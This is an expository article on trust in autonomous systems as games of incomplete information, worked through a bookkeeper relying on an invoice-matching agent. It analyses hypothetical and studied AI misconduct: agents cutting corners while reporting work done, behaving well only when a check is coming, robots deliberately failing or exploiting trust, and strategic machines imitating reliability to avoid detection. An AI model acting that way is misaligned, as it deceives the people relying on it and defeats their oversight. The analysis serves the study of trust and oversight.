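# Trust in Autonomous Systems as Cooperation under Incomplete Information

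## Trust, social dilemmas and hidden types

Research on trust in autonomous systems concerns when people rely on robots and AI systems that choose actions without step-by-step human instruction, and when they should. The person relying on such a system often cannot observe its goals or abilities. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, treat this as a problem of cooperation under incomplete information. At least one party does not know what the other is like, and that alone can prevent them from cooperating even when both would gain.

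Suppose a bookkeeper has a software agent match 400 supplier invoices against delivery notes before the payments go out. She can pay on its results, or she can check every match herself, which uses up most of the time the agent saved. If the agent does the work properly, she does best not to check. If it marks invoices as matched without opening the delivery notes and she doesn't check, her firm may pay for goods that never arrived.

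Trust here means choosing to depend on another party despite the risk of loss if that party fails. The bookkeeper is the trustor and the agent is the trustee. Trustworthiness is the trustee's actual disposition and ability to do what the trustor depends on it to do. The bookkeeper can misjudge this, either by trusting an untrustworthy agent or by wasting an afternoon checking a trustworthy one.

### Four payoffs, three games

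A player cooperates by acting for the joint gain, and defects by giving up that gain for private advantage or safety. The bookkeeper cooperates by letting the agent finish and defects by redoing the work. The agent cooperates by matching properly and defects by doing less than the task requires.

| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **Person defects** | T, S | P, P |

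The person's payoff comes first in each cell. The letters come from the story of two prisoners under questioning, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997): R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T the temptation to defect against a cooperator, S the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone, and P the punishment for mutual defection. The table can apply to a machine that doesn't want anything. *Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021) lets a robot's payoffs represent its own or those of its owners, manufacturers, designers or insurers.

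The order of the four payoffs determines what kind of problem the parties face. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) fix R at 1 and P at 0, then vary T and S to produce three well-known games. The last column below lists each game's Nash equilibria in non-randomised strategies, which are the outcomes where neither party can gain by changing only its own action.

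| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both defect |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | One cooperates, the other defects |
| Stag Hunt | R above T and P, S lowest | Both cooperate, or both defect |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get the payoff P instead of the higher payoff R. It is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which choices that are sensible for each party leave both worse off than cooperation would. In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Each would rather the other dug, but digging alone is still better than staying stuck.

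The Stag Hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can hunt hares alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives payoffs of 4 for sharing the stag, 3 for hunting hare and 0 for waiting for the stag alone. A hunter who is sure of his partner has no reason to desert him, so the hunt fails because of doubt. If the partner turns up with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average, which beats a certain 3 only when p is above 3/4. Two hunters who each put the chance at one half will therefore both hunt hare.

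The bookkeeper's payoffs resemble those of the hunter. For example, sound work she accepts unchecked might be worth 4 to her, work she checks herself 3 whatever the agent did, and unsound work she lets through 0. She doesn't know the agent's payoffs. If the agent gets more from doing sound work when she trusts it (R) than from cutting corners (T), they are in a Stag Hunt. If T is greater than R, the agent will cut corners as soon as she stops checking.

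### Moving first, and playing again

The table does not show that the bookkeeper moves first. Hume illustrated her position with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who helps today must count on his neighbour's help tomorrow, when the neighbour already has his own corn in and has nothing to gain by helping. Both foresee this, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Game theorists call this reasoning, from the last move back to the first, backward induction. By this reasoning, the bookkeeper should check everything if the agent's T exceeds its R and check nothing if not. The "trust game" that experimenters use is in effect a one-sided Prisoner's Dilemma in which T exceeds R, the pessimistic case.

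Razin and Feigh give an example in which the temptation is missing. Their self-driving car, or its maker, gains 30 by driving well when a person hands over control and loses 50 by failing. The person gains 50 from a good ride and loses 50 by crashing under manual control when the car would have coped. So the car will drive well, and the person should hand over control. This argument depends on the person knowing the car's payoffs. It also treats failure as the car's choice, which leaves out a car that would gain by driving well but is unable to. Razin and Feigh also complain that trust games remove questions of capability.

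Repetition can make cooperation pay even where T exceeds R. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability w, and that each party cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns R/(1 − w) on average. Defecting now earns T once and P from then on, which comes to T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperation is therefore the better course when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

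With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is one half. More forgiving strategies can also sustain cooperation. The best known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other party's previous action. But constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many mixtures of cooperation and defection, so repetition makes cooperation possible without ensuring it. The formula also applies only if the machine, or whoever is responsible for it, has something to lose in later rounds. This condition fails for an agent that starts each job afresh and earns its maker the same fee whether it cooperates or defects.

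If both parties know which round is the last, backward induction applies again. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the final round, so neither has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the first. People do not play like this. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Kreps and colleagues in 1982, is that a player who sees some chance that the other is playing tit-for-tat can rationally cooperate until close to the end. On this account, cooperation depends on a player being unsure what the other is like.

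### Turning ignorance into probabilities

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, attributed the slow progress on such games to an infinite regress. If two competing firms do not know each other's costs, the first must guess the second's payoffs, then the second's guess about the first's payoffs, then what the second thinks the first has guessed, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery before play begins that draws each player from a population of possible types. A player's type is the set of private characteristics, such as aims and abilities, that the other player cannot observe. Each player learns only his own type, but all of them know the odds. The result is an ordinary game with a chance move at the start, in which each player picks the action with the highest expected payoff given his own type and those odds.

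For the bookkeeper, let 70 per cent of the agents on the market be careful ones that match every invoice correctly. The others are careless and get each invoice right six times in ten, so they are all but certain to spoil a batch of 400. At 0.70 she is short of the 3/4 she needs, and she should check everything. Now she draws one finished invoice at random and finds it correct. Bayes' rule weights each type by the probability of that result if the agent were of that type:

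P(careful | correct) = (0.70 × 1) / (0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.70 / 0.88 ≈ 0.80

She is now above 3/4 and should let the agent finish. An incorrect invoice would have taken the probability to zero.

The figures are invented and depend heavily on a single invoice. In a real case it would be hard to say where the 70 per cent came from. Harsanyi's main model assumes that all players know the same odds, which game theorists now call a common prior. This is a strong assumption to make about a bookkeeper and a software company. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) proves that a wide class of games has equilibria without it. The proof requires a reference probability measure under which the players' types are independent, and no player may give a positive probability to anything that has zero probability under that measure. The parties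 may therefore disagree about the odds, but the theorem does not show how the bookkeeper would arrive at hers.

Not knowing a party's type is different from not seeing what it did. In Harsanyi's terms, information is *incomplete* when players do not fully know the rules of the game, including the payoffs, and *imperfect* when they do not know the earlier moves. The bookkeeper might understand her agent well and still not see whether it opened delivery note 212. She might also read a full log of its actions and be unsure what it would do with an unfamiliar supplier. Monitoring, which means spending time or money to learn what the other party did, shows its moves directly but gives only evidence about its type.

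The quality of that evidence depends on whether the agent's aims or its abilities are in doubt. Harsanyi listed three things players may not know: what physical outcome follows from their actions, how each of them values the outcomes, and which actions are open to each. He then reduced all three to ignorance about payoffs, for instance by treating an action that a player cannot take as one with a payoff so low that he would never choose it. An agent that cannot read a scanned delivery note and an agent that skips it are therefore alike in the mathematics, but the difference matters to the bookkeeper. The agent that cannot read the scan fails whether or not she is looking, so she can learn something from a sample. If the careless agents are able but work properly only when they can tell that a check is coming, both types produce a correct invoice with probability 1 under such a check, and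 her 0.70 does not change.

### What the word "trust" covers

Writers disagree about what "trust" refers to. In research on organisations, it usually means a state of mind. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a trustor's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" because the trustor expects that party to do something that matters to the trustor, even without being able to monitor or control it. The paper traces trust to the trustee's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, where integrity means keeping to principles that the trustor accepts. Benevolence and integrity together cover roughly what a game theorist would count as the trustee's aims.

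Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation. An employee may work with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any foul play. They also distinguish trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but his staff don't trust him enough to tell him when something goes wrong.

Game theorists have mostly identified trust with the cooperative choice itself, which experimenters can observe. Perret and colleagues object that this conflates an outcome with one of its causes, and so leaves no way to measure what trust contributes to cooperation. They instead take up an older idea from Luhmann's *Trust and Power* (2017), whose part on trust first appeared in German in 1968. Luhmann argues that the future holds far more possibilities than anyone can plan for, and that trust reduces them to a number people can act on. Lewis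 and Weigert (1985), in *Trust as a Social Reality*, stress that trust takes less time and information than prediction, because a person who trusts simply acts as if certain possible futures will not happen. Someone who distrusts has to monitor and call on safeguards. Perret and colleagues therefore count an agent as trusting when it checks its partner less often after a run of good behaviour, a definition that requires no access to anyone's state of mind.

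These definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. A bookkeeper who leaves the agent unmonitored because her employer ordered her to makes the cooperative choice without being willing to rely on the agent. Another is willing to rely on it but keeps monitoring because her auditors insist that she check every tenth match. Defining trust as choosing to depend comes closest to the game theorists' usage, except that cooperating counts as trusting only when the trustor has something to lose, a restriction that Mayer and colleagues would recognise.

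Many philosophers would say that none of this is trust yet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* points out that people rely on chairs and the weather without trusting either. Annette Baier argues that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means counting on their goodwill. Katherine Hawley argues that it means relying on them to meet a commitment. In her example, someone who regularly eats a colleague's surplus lunches merely relies on him, and has no reason to feel betrayed when the lunches stop, unless the colleague has in some way undertaken to bring them. Karen Jones held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, though she allowed that an agent might be artificial.

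In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) explain why sociologists might doubt that people can trust robots. A robot does not trust in return. It can disappoint by breaking down but cannot betray, and it would be odd to demand that it treat anyone as they deserve. A sociologist could conclude that roboticists who think they study trust are studying something else. Wacquez and colleagues prefer a compromise. They broaden trust to mean an unreflective way of engaging with a situation, which would also apply to machines.

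A game model doesn't need to settle this question, because it uses only the size of the possible loss and its probability. The bookkeeper's firm loses the same amount from a false match whether the appropriate response is indignation or a bug report. Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance together with a belief that the other will perform, from affective trust, which adds the belief that the other ought to perform and will do so for that reason. The models need only the predictive sense. If people feel betrayed by a machine, a model can include that feeling as a lower S, much as Razin and Feigh count a driver's regret among the payoffs.

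Baier's claim that trust might not survive inspection of its roots bears directly on the models. A person who secretly follows a driver home to make sure he goes there seems to have stopped trusting him. Between people, checking may therefore damage trust as well as take time. If an agent cannot notice the inspection, the damage could be limited to the person who checks.

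## When to rely on a machine whose type is unknown

The bookkeeper decides whether to rely on the agent before the agent acts. Economists study such decisions with the trust game. The first player either relies on the second or declines, and declining ends the game. If she relies on him, he either does what she was counting on or takes advantage of her. *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo, 2007) gives the example of an investor who could earn 100 from an opportunity by herself, while a partner could earn 200 from it. If she tells him about it, he can give her 150 and keep 50, or he can keep all 200.

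Four conditions on the payoffs describe this situation. The letters mean the same as in the earlier table, except that P is now what each player gets when the first player declines. Each player has its own R.

| Condition | Payoffs | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | First player: S < P | She gets 0 if he keeps everything, 100 alone |
| Improvement | First player: R > P | She gets 150 if he shares, 100 alone |
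| Temptation | Second player: T > R | He gets 200 by keeping everything, 50 by sharing |
| Mutual gain | Second player: R > P | He gets 50 by sharing, less if she never tells him |

Most writers say that trust requires three conditions: the truster could lose by relying on the other party (exposure), could gain by it (improvement), and the other party has a reason to let the truster down (temptation). They disagree about whether both parties must stand to gain, because people also trust others who would rather be left alone. Bacharach and colleagues mention an escaping prisoner of war who trusts a cottager to hide him at the risk of the cottager's own life.

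By backward induction, the investor expects the partner to keep all 200, so she says nothing and earns 100. If the partner earns nothing without her, each ends up with 50 less than if he had shared. This reasoning holds only if she is sure that he is tempted to keep everything and cares only about money.

### How people play the trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe tested this prediction with the investment game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). Both players started with $10. The first could pass any part of hers to an anonymous partner, the experimenters tripled whatever she passed, and the partner chose how much to return. Each pair played once under a double-blind procedure, which ruled out reputation, contracts and punishment. By the same reasoning as before, first players should pass nothing.

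According to *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, EconPort's summary for students, 30 of the 32 first players sent their partners some money, and five sent the full $10. Of the 28 partners who were sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and twelve returned more than the first player had sent. Another 28 pairs played after reading a report on what the first 32 pairs had done.

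| | No information | Shown earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount passed | $5.16 | $5.36 |
| Average net result for first player | −$0.50 | +$1.10 |
| Average returned on $5 | $7.17 | $7.14 |
| Average returned on $10 | $10.20 | $13.17 |

The prediction clearly fails for first players, but the evidence for their partners is mixed, since many of them did keep the money. The improvement in returns among the informed pairs was significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it is weak evidence that knowing a group's past conduct makes people more trustworthy. The small average loss in the uninformed group is a more robust finding. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that many later experiments have replicated it, and infer that people who saw trust purely as an investment would keep making bad investments.

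One possible reason an anonymous partner returns anything is that people keep faith because they believe someone is counting on them. Bacharach and colleagues tested this by asking first players how confident they were, and second players how confident they thought the first players were. The second players' answers strongly predicted whether they kept faith. The bookkeeper may hope for this motive in a junior clerk, but these results give her no reason to expect it in a software agent.

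### The break-even probability

A first player who is unsure of her partner's type faces a bet. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, illustrates this with a manager at Hambros, a London merchant bank. A Norwegian shipowner phoned to ask for £200,000 within half an hour, because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without payment. The manager arranged the money in minutes, without a signed contract.

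Coleman argues that such a decision depends on three quantities. Let G be what the trustor gains, compared with declining, if the trustee performs. Let L be what she loses, again compared with declining, if the trustee fails, and let p be the probability of good performance. Relying pays on average when

pG > (1 − p)L.

Coleman writes this as p/(1 − p) > L/G, and it rearranges to

p > L/(L + G).

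The right-hand side is the break-even probability. With the bookkeeper's payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, G is 1 and L is 3, which gives 3/4, as before.

For someone indifferent to risk, only the ratio of loss to gain matters, so a loss nine times the gain requires a probability of 0.9 whether the sums are in pence or millions. A more cautious trustor can measure G and L in utility instead of money. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James 2001) describes a version by Snijders and Keren that does this and can also include the regret the trustor would feel at having trusted the wrong party.

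The Hambros manager knew to the pound how much he could lose. He could only guess at his gain, which was future business, and he was least certain of p, the chance of repayment. Coleman uses the rule to explain why bankers put so much effort into gathering information. The information moves their estimate of p away from the point where lending and refusing look equally good.

In *Towards Machines that Trust*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) derive a simple form of the rule for the investment game. Suppose that with probability p the partner returns a share α of what he receives, and otherwise returns nothing. If the experimenters multiply the money by K, each dollar passed brings back αpK dollars on average. The first player should pass everything if αpK is above 1 and nothing if it is below. When the money triples and a reliable partner would return half, p has to exceed 2/3 for the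 first player to pass anything.

This all-or-nothing advice assumes that the return per dollar does not fall as the transfer grows. In Berg and colleagues' uninformed group, players who passed $5 got back $1.43 per dollar and those who passed $10 got back $1.02, so passing $5 earned more. Only six players passed $5 and five passed $10, too few to be conclusive. But if a machine performs worse when more is at stake, a trustor may do best to rely on it only in part. The bookkeeper could pay small invoices based on the agent's results and check the large ones herself.

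### Good aims and ability together

Suppose checking a batch takes time worth $40 to the bookkeeper's firm, and paying on a badly matched batch would cost it $400. If she relies on the agent and it performs, the firm gains $40. If it fails, the firm loses $400 but saves the $40 of checking, so L is 360. The break-even probability is 360/400, or 0.9.

Coleman distinguishes a trustee's integrity from its capability, and the bookkeeper needs both. She puts the chance that the agent has the right aims at 95 per cent. If it has, she puts the chance that it is competent to match the whole batch at 93 per cent. Each figure is above 0.9, but

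0.95 × 0.93 ≈ 0.884,

which is below it. Relying would bring in $35.34 on average and lose $41.94, a net loss of $6.60 a batch. She should check.

She can multiply the two figures only because the 93 per cent refers to agents with the right aims. If it referred to all agents on the market, the answer would depend on how many had both failings. If every badly aimed agent were also incompetent, 93 per cent of agents would be sound and she should rely, but if no agent had both failings, only 88 per cent would be sound. A vendor that publishes separate scores for good conduct and accuracy therefore hasn't told her enough to decide, even if both scores are correct. Each further requirement lowers the result. For example, a 95 per cent chance that nobody has tampered with the agent's instructions would reduce it to about 0.84.

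### A sound machine left unused

Suppose this agent is sound. The bookkeeper can't tell, so she still checks its work, and the firm loses the $40 it could have saved. If the vendor earns $15 on each batch that a client accepts unchecked, the vendor loses that too. This is a social dilemma even though the agent would have cooperated. She was right to check given what she knew, but the firm and the vendor are both worse off than if she had relied on the agent. James makes the same point about employment, where someone who would be trustworthy in any circumstances may go untrusted because of the employer's impression of them.

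Over 1,000 such batches from different agents, about 884 would be sound. By checking them all, she forgoes about $35,300 in savings and avoids about $41,900 in losses. Her policy is correct because the avoided losses exceed the forgone savings, but the sound agents' vendors and her own firm bear its cost. If she could tell sound agents from unsound ones, she would keep the savings and still avoid the losses, so she should pay up to $35.34 a batch for information that reveals an agent's type.

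James objects that the rule takes p as given, with no account of where the estimate comes from. He also objects that declining to trust ends the game in these models, when in practice people can monitor, insure or go to court. The bookkeeper's example avoids part of the second objection, since her alternative to relying on the machine is to check everything, but it leaves out measures that take less work, such as checking a sample.

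### Conditions for trusting a robot

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, wanted conditions that a robot could apply by itself, so that it could recognise when a person was trusting it. They define trust as a belief, held by someone who has put an outcome at risk, that the trustee will act to reduce the risk. The trustor must act without knowing what the trustee will do. They then set four conditions:

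1. If the trustor relies, her payoff depends on what the trustee does, by more than some minimum amount.
2. If she declines, her payoff hardly depends on the trustee.
3. She prefers well-placed trust to declining, and declining to misplaced trust.
4. She believes that the trustee will perform with a probability above some constant k.

This list leaves out the trustee's payoffs, so it requires neither temptation nor mutual gain. Wagner and colleagues don't give a value for k, but Coleman's ratio can supply one. They measure risk as the difference between the good and bad outcomes of relying, multiplied by the chance of the bad one, and compare it with the trustor's tolerance for risk. In the bookkeeper's case, the difference is $400 and the chance is 0.1165, so the risk is $46.60. For someone who maximises the average result, the tolerance equals the gain of $40, because (1 − p)(L + G) < G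 is Coleman's condition rearranged. A more cautious person would set a lower tolerance.

To test whether people recognise such situations, Wagner and colleagues gave 128 online participants short stories about investing, finding a way out and hiring. Each ended with a character's decision, and participants said whether it showed trust. Their answers matched the framework in 93 per cent of responses to stories that met its payoff conditions, but in only 66 per cent of responses to stories that broke them, so some people see trust even when those conditions are not met. The study tested how people use the word "trust" and gives little guidance on when they would rely on a robot.

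The stories also spelled out both alternatives, which real situations seldom do. In the team's simulated mazes, some participants kept following a robot that had guided them badly because they thought a poor guide was better than none. An observer who assumed they had a safe alternative would have overestimated their trust. The same mistake would distort G and L, which compare relying on the machine with what the person would otherwise have done.

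### Who controls the payoffs

Wagner and colleagues' requirement that declining be nearly independent of the trustee does not fit the self-driving car described by Razin and Feigh. They include the person's feelings about the option not taken:

| Person's payoff | Car drives well if used | Car fails if used |
|---|---|---|
| **Hands over control** | 50 | −100 |
| **Drives manually** | −50 | 30 |

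The −50 represents crashing while driving and the regret that follows. The 30 represents the satisfaction of declining and then hearing that the system doesn't work. Handing over control is better by 100 if the car is good, and driving is better by 130 if it is bad, so the two choices break even when the probability that the car is good is 130/230, or about 0.57. If both payoffs from driving were zero, that probability would be 100/150, or about 0.67. In this example, the feelings the person expects after declining make it reasonable to hand over control at a lower probability.

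Razin and Feigh then split the person's payoffs according to who controls them, using a method from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology. They first scale the payoffs by dividing each by the largest, here 100. *Own control* is the average advantage of handing over rather than driving, with the car's two possible behaviours weighted equally. It is −0.15, which slightly favours driving. *Partner control* is the average advantage to the person of a good car over a bad one, averaged across the person's two choices. It is 0.35. *Joint control* is the average advantage of matching the choice to the car, by using a good one or refusing a bad one. It is 1.15, by far the largest of the three, so most of what the person stands to gain or lose depends on judging the car correctly.

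The break-even probability can be written in these terms as

½ − own control/(2 × joint control),

which again gives 0.57. Razin and Feigh also adapt a trust index from the psychologist John Gottman's work on couples, equal to ½ + own control/(2 × partner control). For the car it is 0.29. They interpret a value below one half as trust that incentives draw out of a reluctant person. Unlike Coleman's rule, the index isn't compared with any estimate of the car's reliability, so it may help predict what people do but can't tell them whether relying would pay.

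Two studies tested such predictions. The first reanalysed a competition in which 116 students had played 240 games for money. Razin and Feigh kept the 106 games that met the exposure and improvement conditions, whether or not the second player was tempted. Backward induction accounted for 75.3 per cent of the variance in first players' trust and 97.6 per cent of the variance in second players' trustworthiness, partly because it predicts that people will trust when the second player is not tempted. The best models of first players used the trust index and the second player's gain from honouring trust, and outperformed models based on fairness or equality.

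In the second study, 60 people recruited online each read eight scenarios about relying on another person or a machine, such as a GPS device or an emergency robot. Backward induction now accounted for only 55.6 per cent of the variance. Models built on the control measures again did better. One reproduced every decision in the data, but it had been fitted to those decisions, and the models' errors rose markedly on decisions they had not been fitted to. The models fitted about equally well whether the partner was a human or a machine. This is weak evidence that people treat the two alike, because most participants said they had paid more attention to the payoff table than to the story.

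### Can a machine be tempted?

A calculator gains nothing by giving a wrong answer, and one might say the same of any machine. If so, the trust game's pessimistic prediction doesn't apply. Razin and Feigh lean toward this view and expect games that always include temptation to be very rare between people and machines. In seven of their 34 scenarios, the story implied that the trustee would do better by honoring the trust.

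They also found a correlation of −0.96 between temptation and the prediction that the first player will trust. They regard this as a contradiction within standard theory, but it is closer to a restatement of that theory, which predicts no trust because the second player is tempted.

A machine without wants can still serve its maker's financial interests. Suppose the bookkeeper's vendor charges a flat fee and pays for computing each time the agent opens a delivery note, so it saves money when the agent opens fewer. If clients seldom notice, the vendor is tempted to configure the agent that way, months before the bookkeeper sees an invoice. The temptation is weaker if the vendor must compensate clients for false matches, so the bookkeeper would learn more about how the agent is likely to behave from the contract than from asking whether software can want anything.

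Conflict can also arise when people give the same agent different instructions. The finance director may have told it to clear every invoice by Friday, while the bookkeeper needs each one matched. An agent that puts the deadline first will skip notes late on Thursday. To the bookkeeper, this looks the same as temptation, although the agent is following another supervisor's instruction and the vendor gains nothing.

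Developers can also build temptation into a machine's objective. Many train machines by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward for good results shapes what the machine does. Wagner and colleagues point out that these reward functions resemble the payoff functions of game theory. If skipping a note scores higher than opening it, the rewards meet the trust game's condition for temptation, T > R, even if the machine has no desires. A developer can remove this temptation with a large enough penalty. In James's model, a worker suffers a personal loss for each unit by which he falls short of the agreed effort, and he works honestly if that loss is at least as large as the effort he saves. By the same arithmetic, if opening a note takes 2 points off the agent's score, a penalty of more than 2 points for each skipped note is enough, as long as the training process detects every skipped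 note. A trained machine may not keep maximising the reward it was trained with, so its reward function is evidence of its type but not proof.

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) examines a robot whose objective can differ from the person's. The robot knows both objectives, while the person knows only his own and has to infer the robot's from its actions. One version of the robot models him as trusting, meaning that he interprets its actions as if it had nothing to gain by misleading him. In the analysis, such a robot can end up exploiting his trust. In a user study, robots of this kind, given only an objective and a model of the person, convinced participants that the robots' objective differed from theirs, and participants adapted by involving themselves more in the task.

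### Reliance without temptation

If the bookkeeper is certain that her machine has none of these conflicts, she only needs to know whether it is competent. If 93 per cent of such agents are competent, she is above the 0.9 threshold and should rely on it. If 88 per cent are, she should check, so the competent ones again go unused and the joint gain disappears, even though none of the agents is capable of betrayal.

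The two sides can also fail to coordinate. Suppose it costs the vendor $10 a batch to keep its reader for scanned delivery notes up to date, and it must decide whether to pay this before it knows whether clients will rely on the agent. It earns its $15 only if a client accepts the batch unchecked and the work is sound. If clients rely on the agent, the vendor makes $5 a batch by maintaining the reader and nothing by neglecting it, so it has no incentive to skip maintenance. If clients check everything, the vendor loses $10 a batch by maintaining the reader.

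This is a Stag Hunt. In one equilibrium, the vendor maintains the reader and the bookkeeper relies on it. In the other, the vendor neglects it and she checks its work. The vendor should maintain the reader only if it thinks the chance that clients will rely on it is above 2/3, since 15 × 2/3 = 10. The bookkeeper should rely on the reader only if she thinks the chance of sound work is above 0.9. If the vendor puts the chance of reliance at one half, it will let the reader decay, and she will then be right to check. If the vendor could see her commit to relying on the reader before it spent the money, it would maintain the reader, and she could safely commit.

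## What a record of good behaviour shows

The bookkeeper needs a probability above 0.9 to rely on the agent, and so far she has had to guess it. She could instead check every batch for a while and count how many are sound. How much she can learn from that count depends on whether the agent, or the vendor that configures it, has a reason to behave well while she is counting.

### Counting successes

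Start with an agent that has no such reason. It gets each batch right with some fixed chance, whether or not anyone checks. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a chance of this kind with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β). Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. If the bookkeeper begins with α = β = 1, which treats every success rate as equally likely, then after s sound batches and f bad ones she should put the chance that the next batch is sound at

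(s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

Eight sound batches in a row bring this to exactly 0.9, and a ninth brings it to 10/11, or about 0.91, so she can stop checking after nine. If one batch along the way were bad, she would need 18 sound ones instead.

Nine batches are still a short record. There is about a 35 per cent chance that the agent's true success rate is below 0.9, and only an even chance that it gets all of the next ten batches right. This doesn't change her decision about the tenth batch, because the break-even rule uses only the average, but she would be rash to promise her employer a quarter without errors.

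In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) use the same distribution to estimate how much a person trusts a robot, given what the robot has done so far. They treat trust as a state of mind, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. They wanted a model that agreed with three earlier findings: a person's trust depends heavily on what it was a moment before, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilises with experience. Simply counting successes and failures already produces this pattern once the record is good. After nine successes, a tenth raises the estimate by less than 0.01, while a failure lowers it by nearly 0.08.

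According to *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), Guo and Yang tested their model on existing data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical prediction error, was 0.072. That is a close fit if the scale runs from 0 to 1, as the Beta distribution does. But the model predicts people's attitudes, so it could be accurate even if everyone trusted the drones too much.

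Counting also assumes that one trial is much like another. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that violates this assumption. It plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's trust. The robot infers that trust from their interactions, predicts how its actions would change it, and chooses actions to get the best long-term result for the human-robot team. In the studies, it handled low-risk objects first to build trust, and sometimes failed on purpose to bring the person's trust to a level at which the team did better.

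Someone who counted this robot's successes could overestimate or underestimate its ability, because the early successes came from objects that mattered little and some of the failures were deliberate. The distortion was harmless because the robot was working for the team, but a machine whose aims differ from the person's could distort its record in the same way.

### Imitating a reliable partner

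Suppose now that the machine gains by defecting and knows that the person is keeping a record. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, analysed this situation for two players whom they call ROW and COL. Here ROW is the machine and COL the person. In each round both choose at once, and the person's payoff comes first in each cell:

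| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | 1, 1 | b, a |
| **Person defects** | a, b | 0, 0 |

The temptation a is greater than 1 and the sucker's payoff b is below 0, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Kreps and colleagues also require a + b to be less than 2, so that taking turns exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation. The game lasts a known number of rounds, both sides see all earlier moves, and each side's payoffs are added up over the rounds. If the person were sure that the machine maximised its own total, both would defect from the first round, by backward induction.

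She thinks there is a small probability q that the machine can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise the machine is strategic, meaning it picks whatever earns it most over the rest of the game. The proof concerns sequential equilibria, in which every move is the best available from that point on, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Let n be the number of rounds left, including the current one.

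1. Suppose it becomes common knowledge that the machine is strategic: both sides know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Backward induction then applies, and both defect for the rest of the game and earn 0.
2. If the person has just defected, a strategic machine defects in return. A tit-for-tat machine would never cooperate at that point, so cooperating would expose the strategic one. It would lose by this in the present round and earn nothing afterwards.
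3. If the person has just cooperated, she can keep cooperating until the machine defects and then defect for good. Against tit-for-tat this earns her n. Against a strategic machine it earns her b at worst, since she is caught out only once. On average she can expect at least qn + b.
4. If she has just defected, either type of machine will now defect, so its move tells her nothing. She can cooperate anyway, accept b for this round, and then follow the plan of cooperating until the machine defects. This gives her at least q(n − 1) + 2b.
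5. These guarantees to the person still hold if the strategic machine imitates tit-for-tat. A machine that copies her moves finishes within a − b of her own total, because she can exploit it at most one more time than it exploits her. By imitating tit-for-tat, the strategic machine can therefore secure at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a.
6. Now let the strategic machine consider defecting against a person who has been cooperating. It would get at most a in this round and 0 from then on. If it cooperates, it gets at least b in this round and at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a in the rest.

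Cooperating is better if b + q(n − 2) + 3b − a is greater than a, which is the case when

n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

With a = 1.5, b = −1 and q = 0.1, the right-hand side is 72. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the strategic machine will therefore imitate tit-for-tat for at least the first 928, even though defecting in any one of them would earn it more in that round. If q is 0.01, the right-hand side rises to 702. The proof also limits the number of rounds in which either side defects. Because this limit does not grow with the length of the game, both sides cooperate in nearly every round of a long enough game.

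The person learns nothing about the machine's type during those 928 rounds. Both types were certain to do what she saw, so Bayes' rule gives

P(tit-for-tat | clean record) = (q × 1)/(q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1) = q.

Her probability that the machine is not strategic is still 0.1, where it began. Game theorists call this pooling. Different types behave alike, so behaviour does not reveal which type she faces. Types separate when they behave differently. If a strategic machine would defect half the time in some late round, then seeing the machine cooperate in that round would raise her probability from 0.1 to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18.

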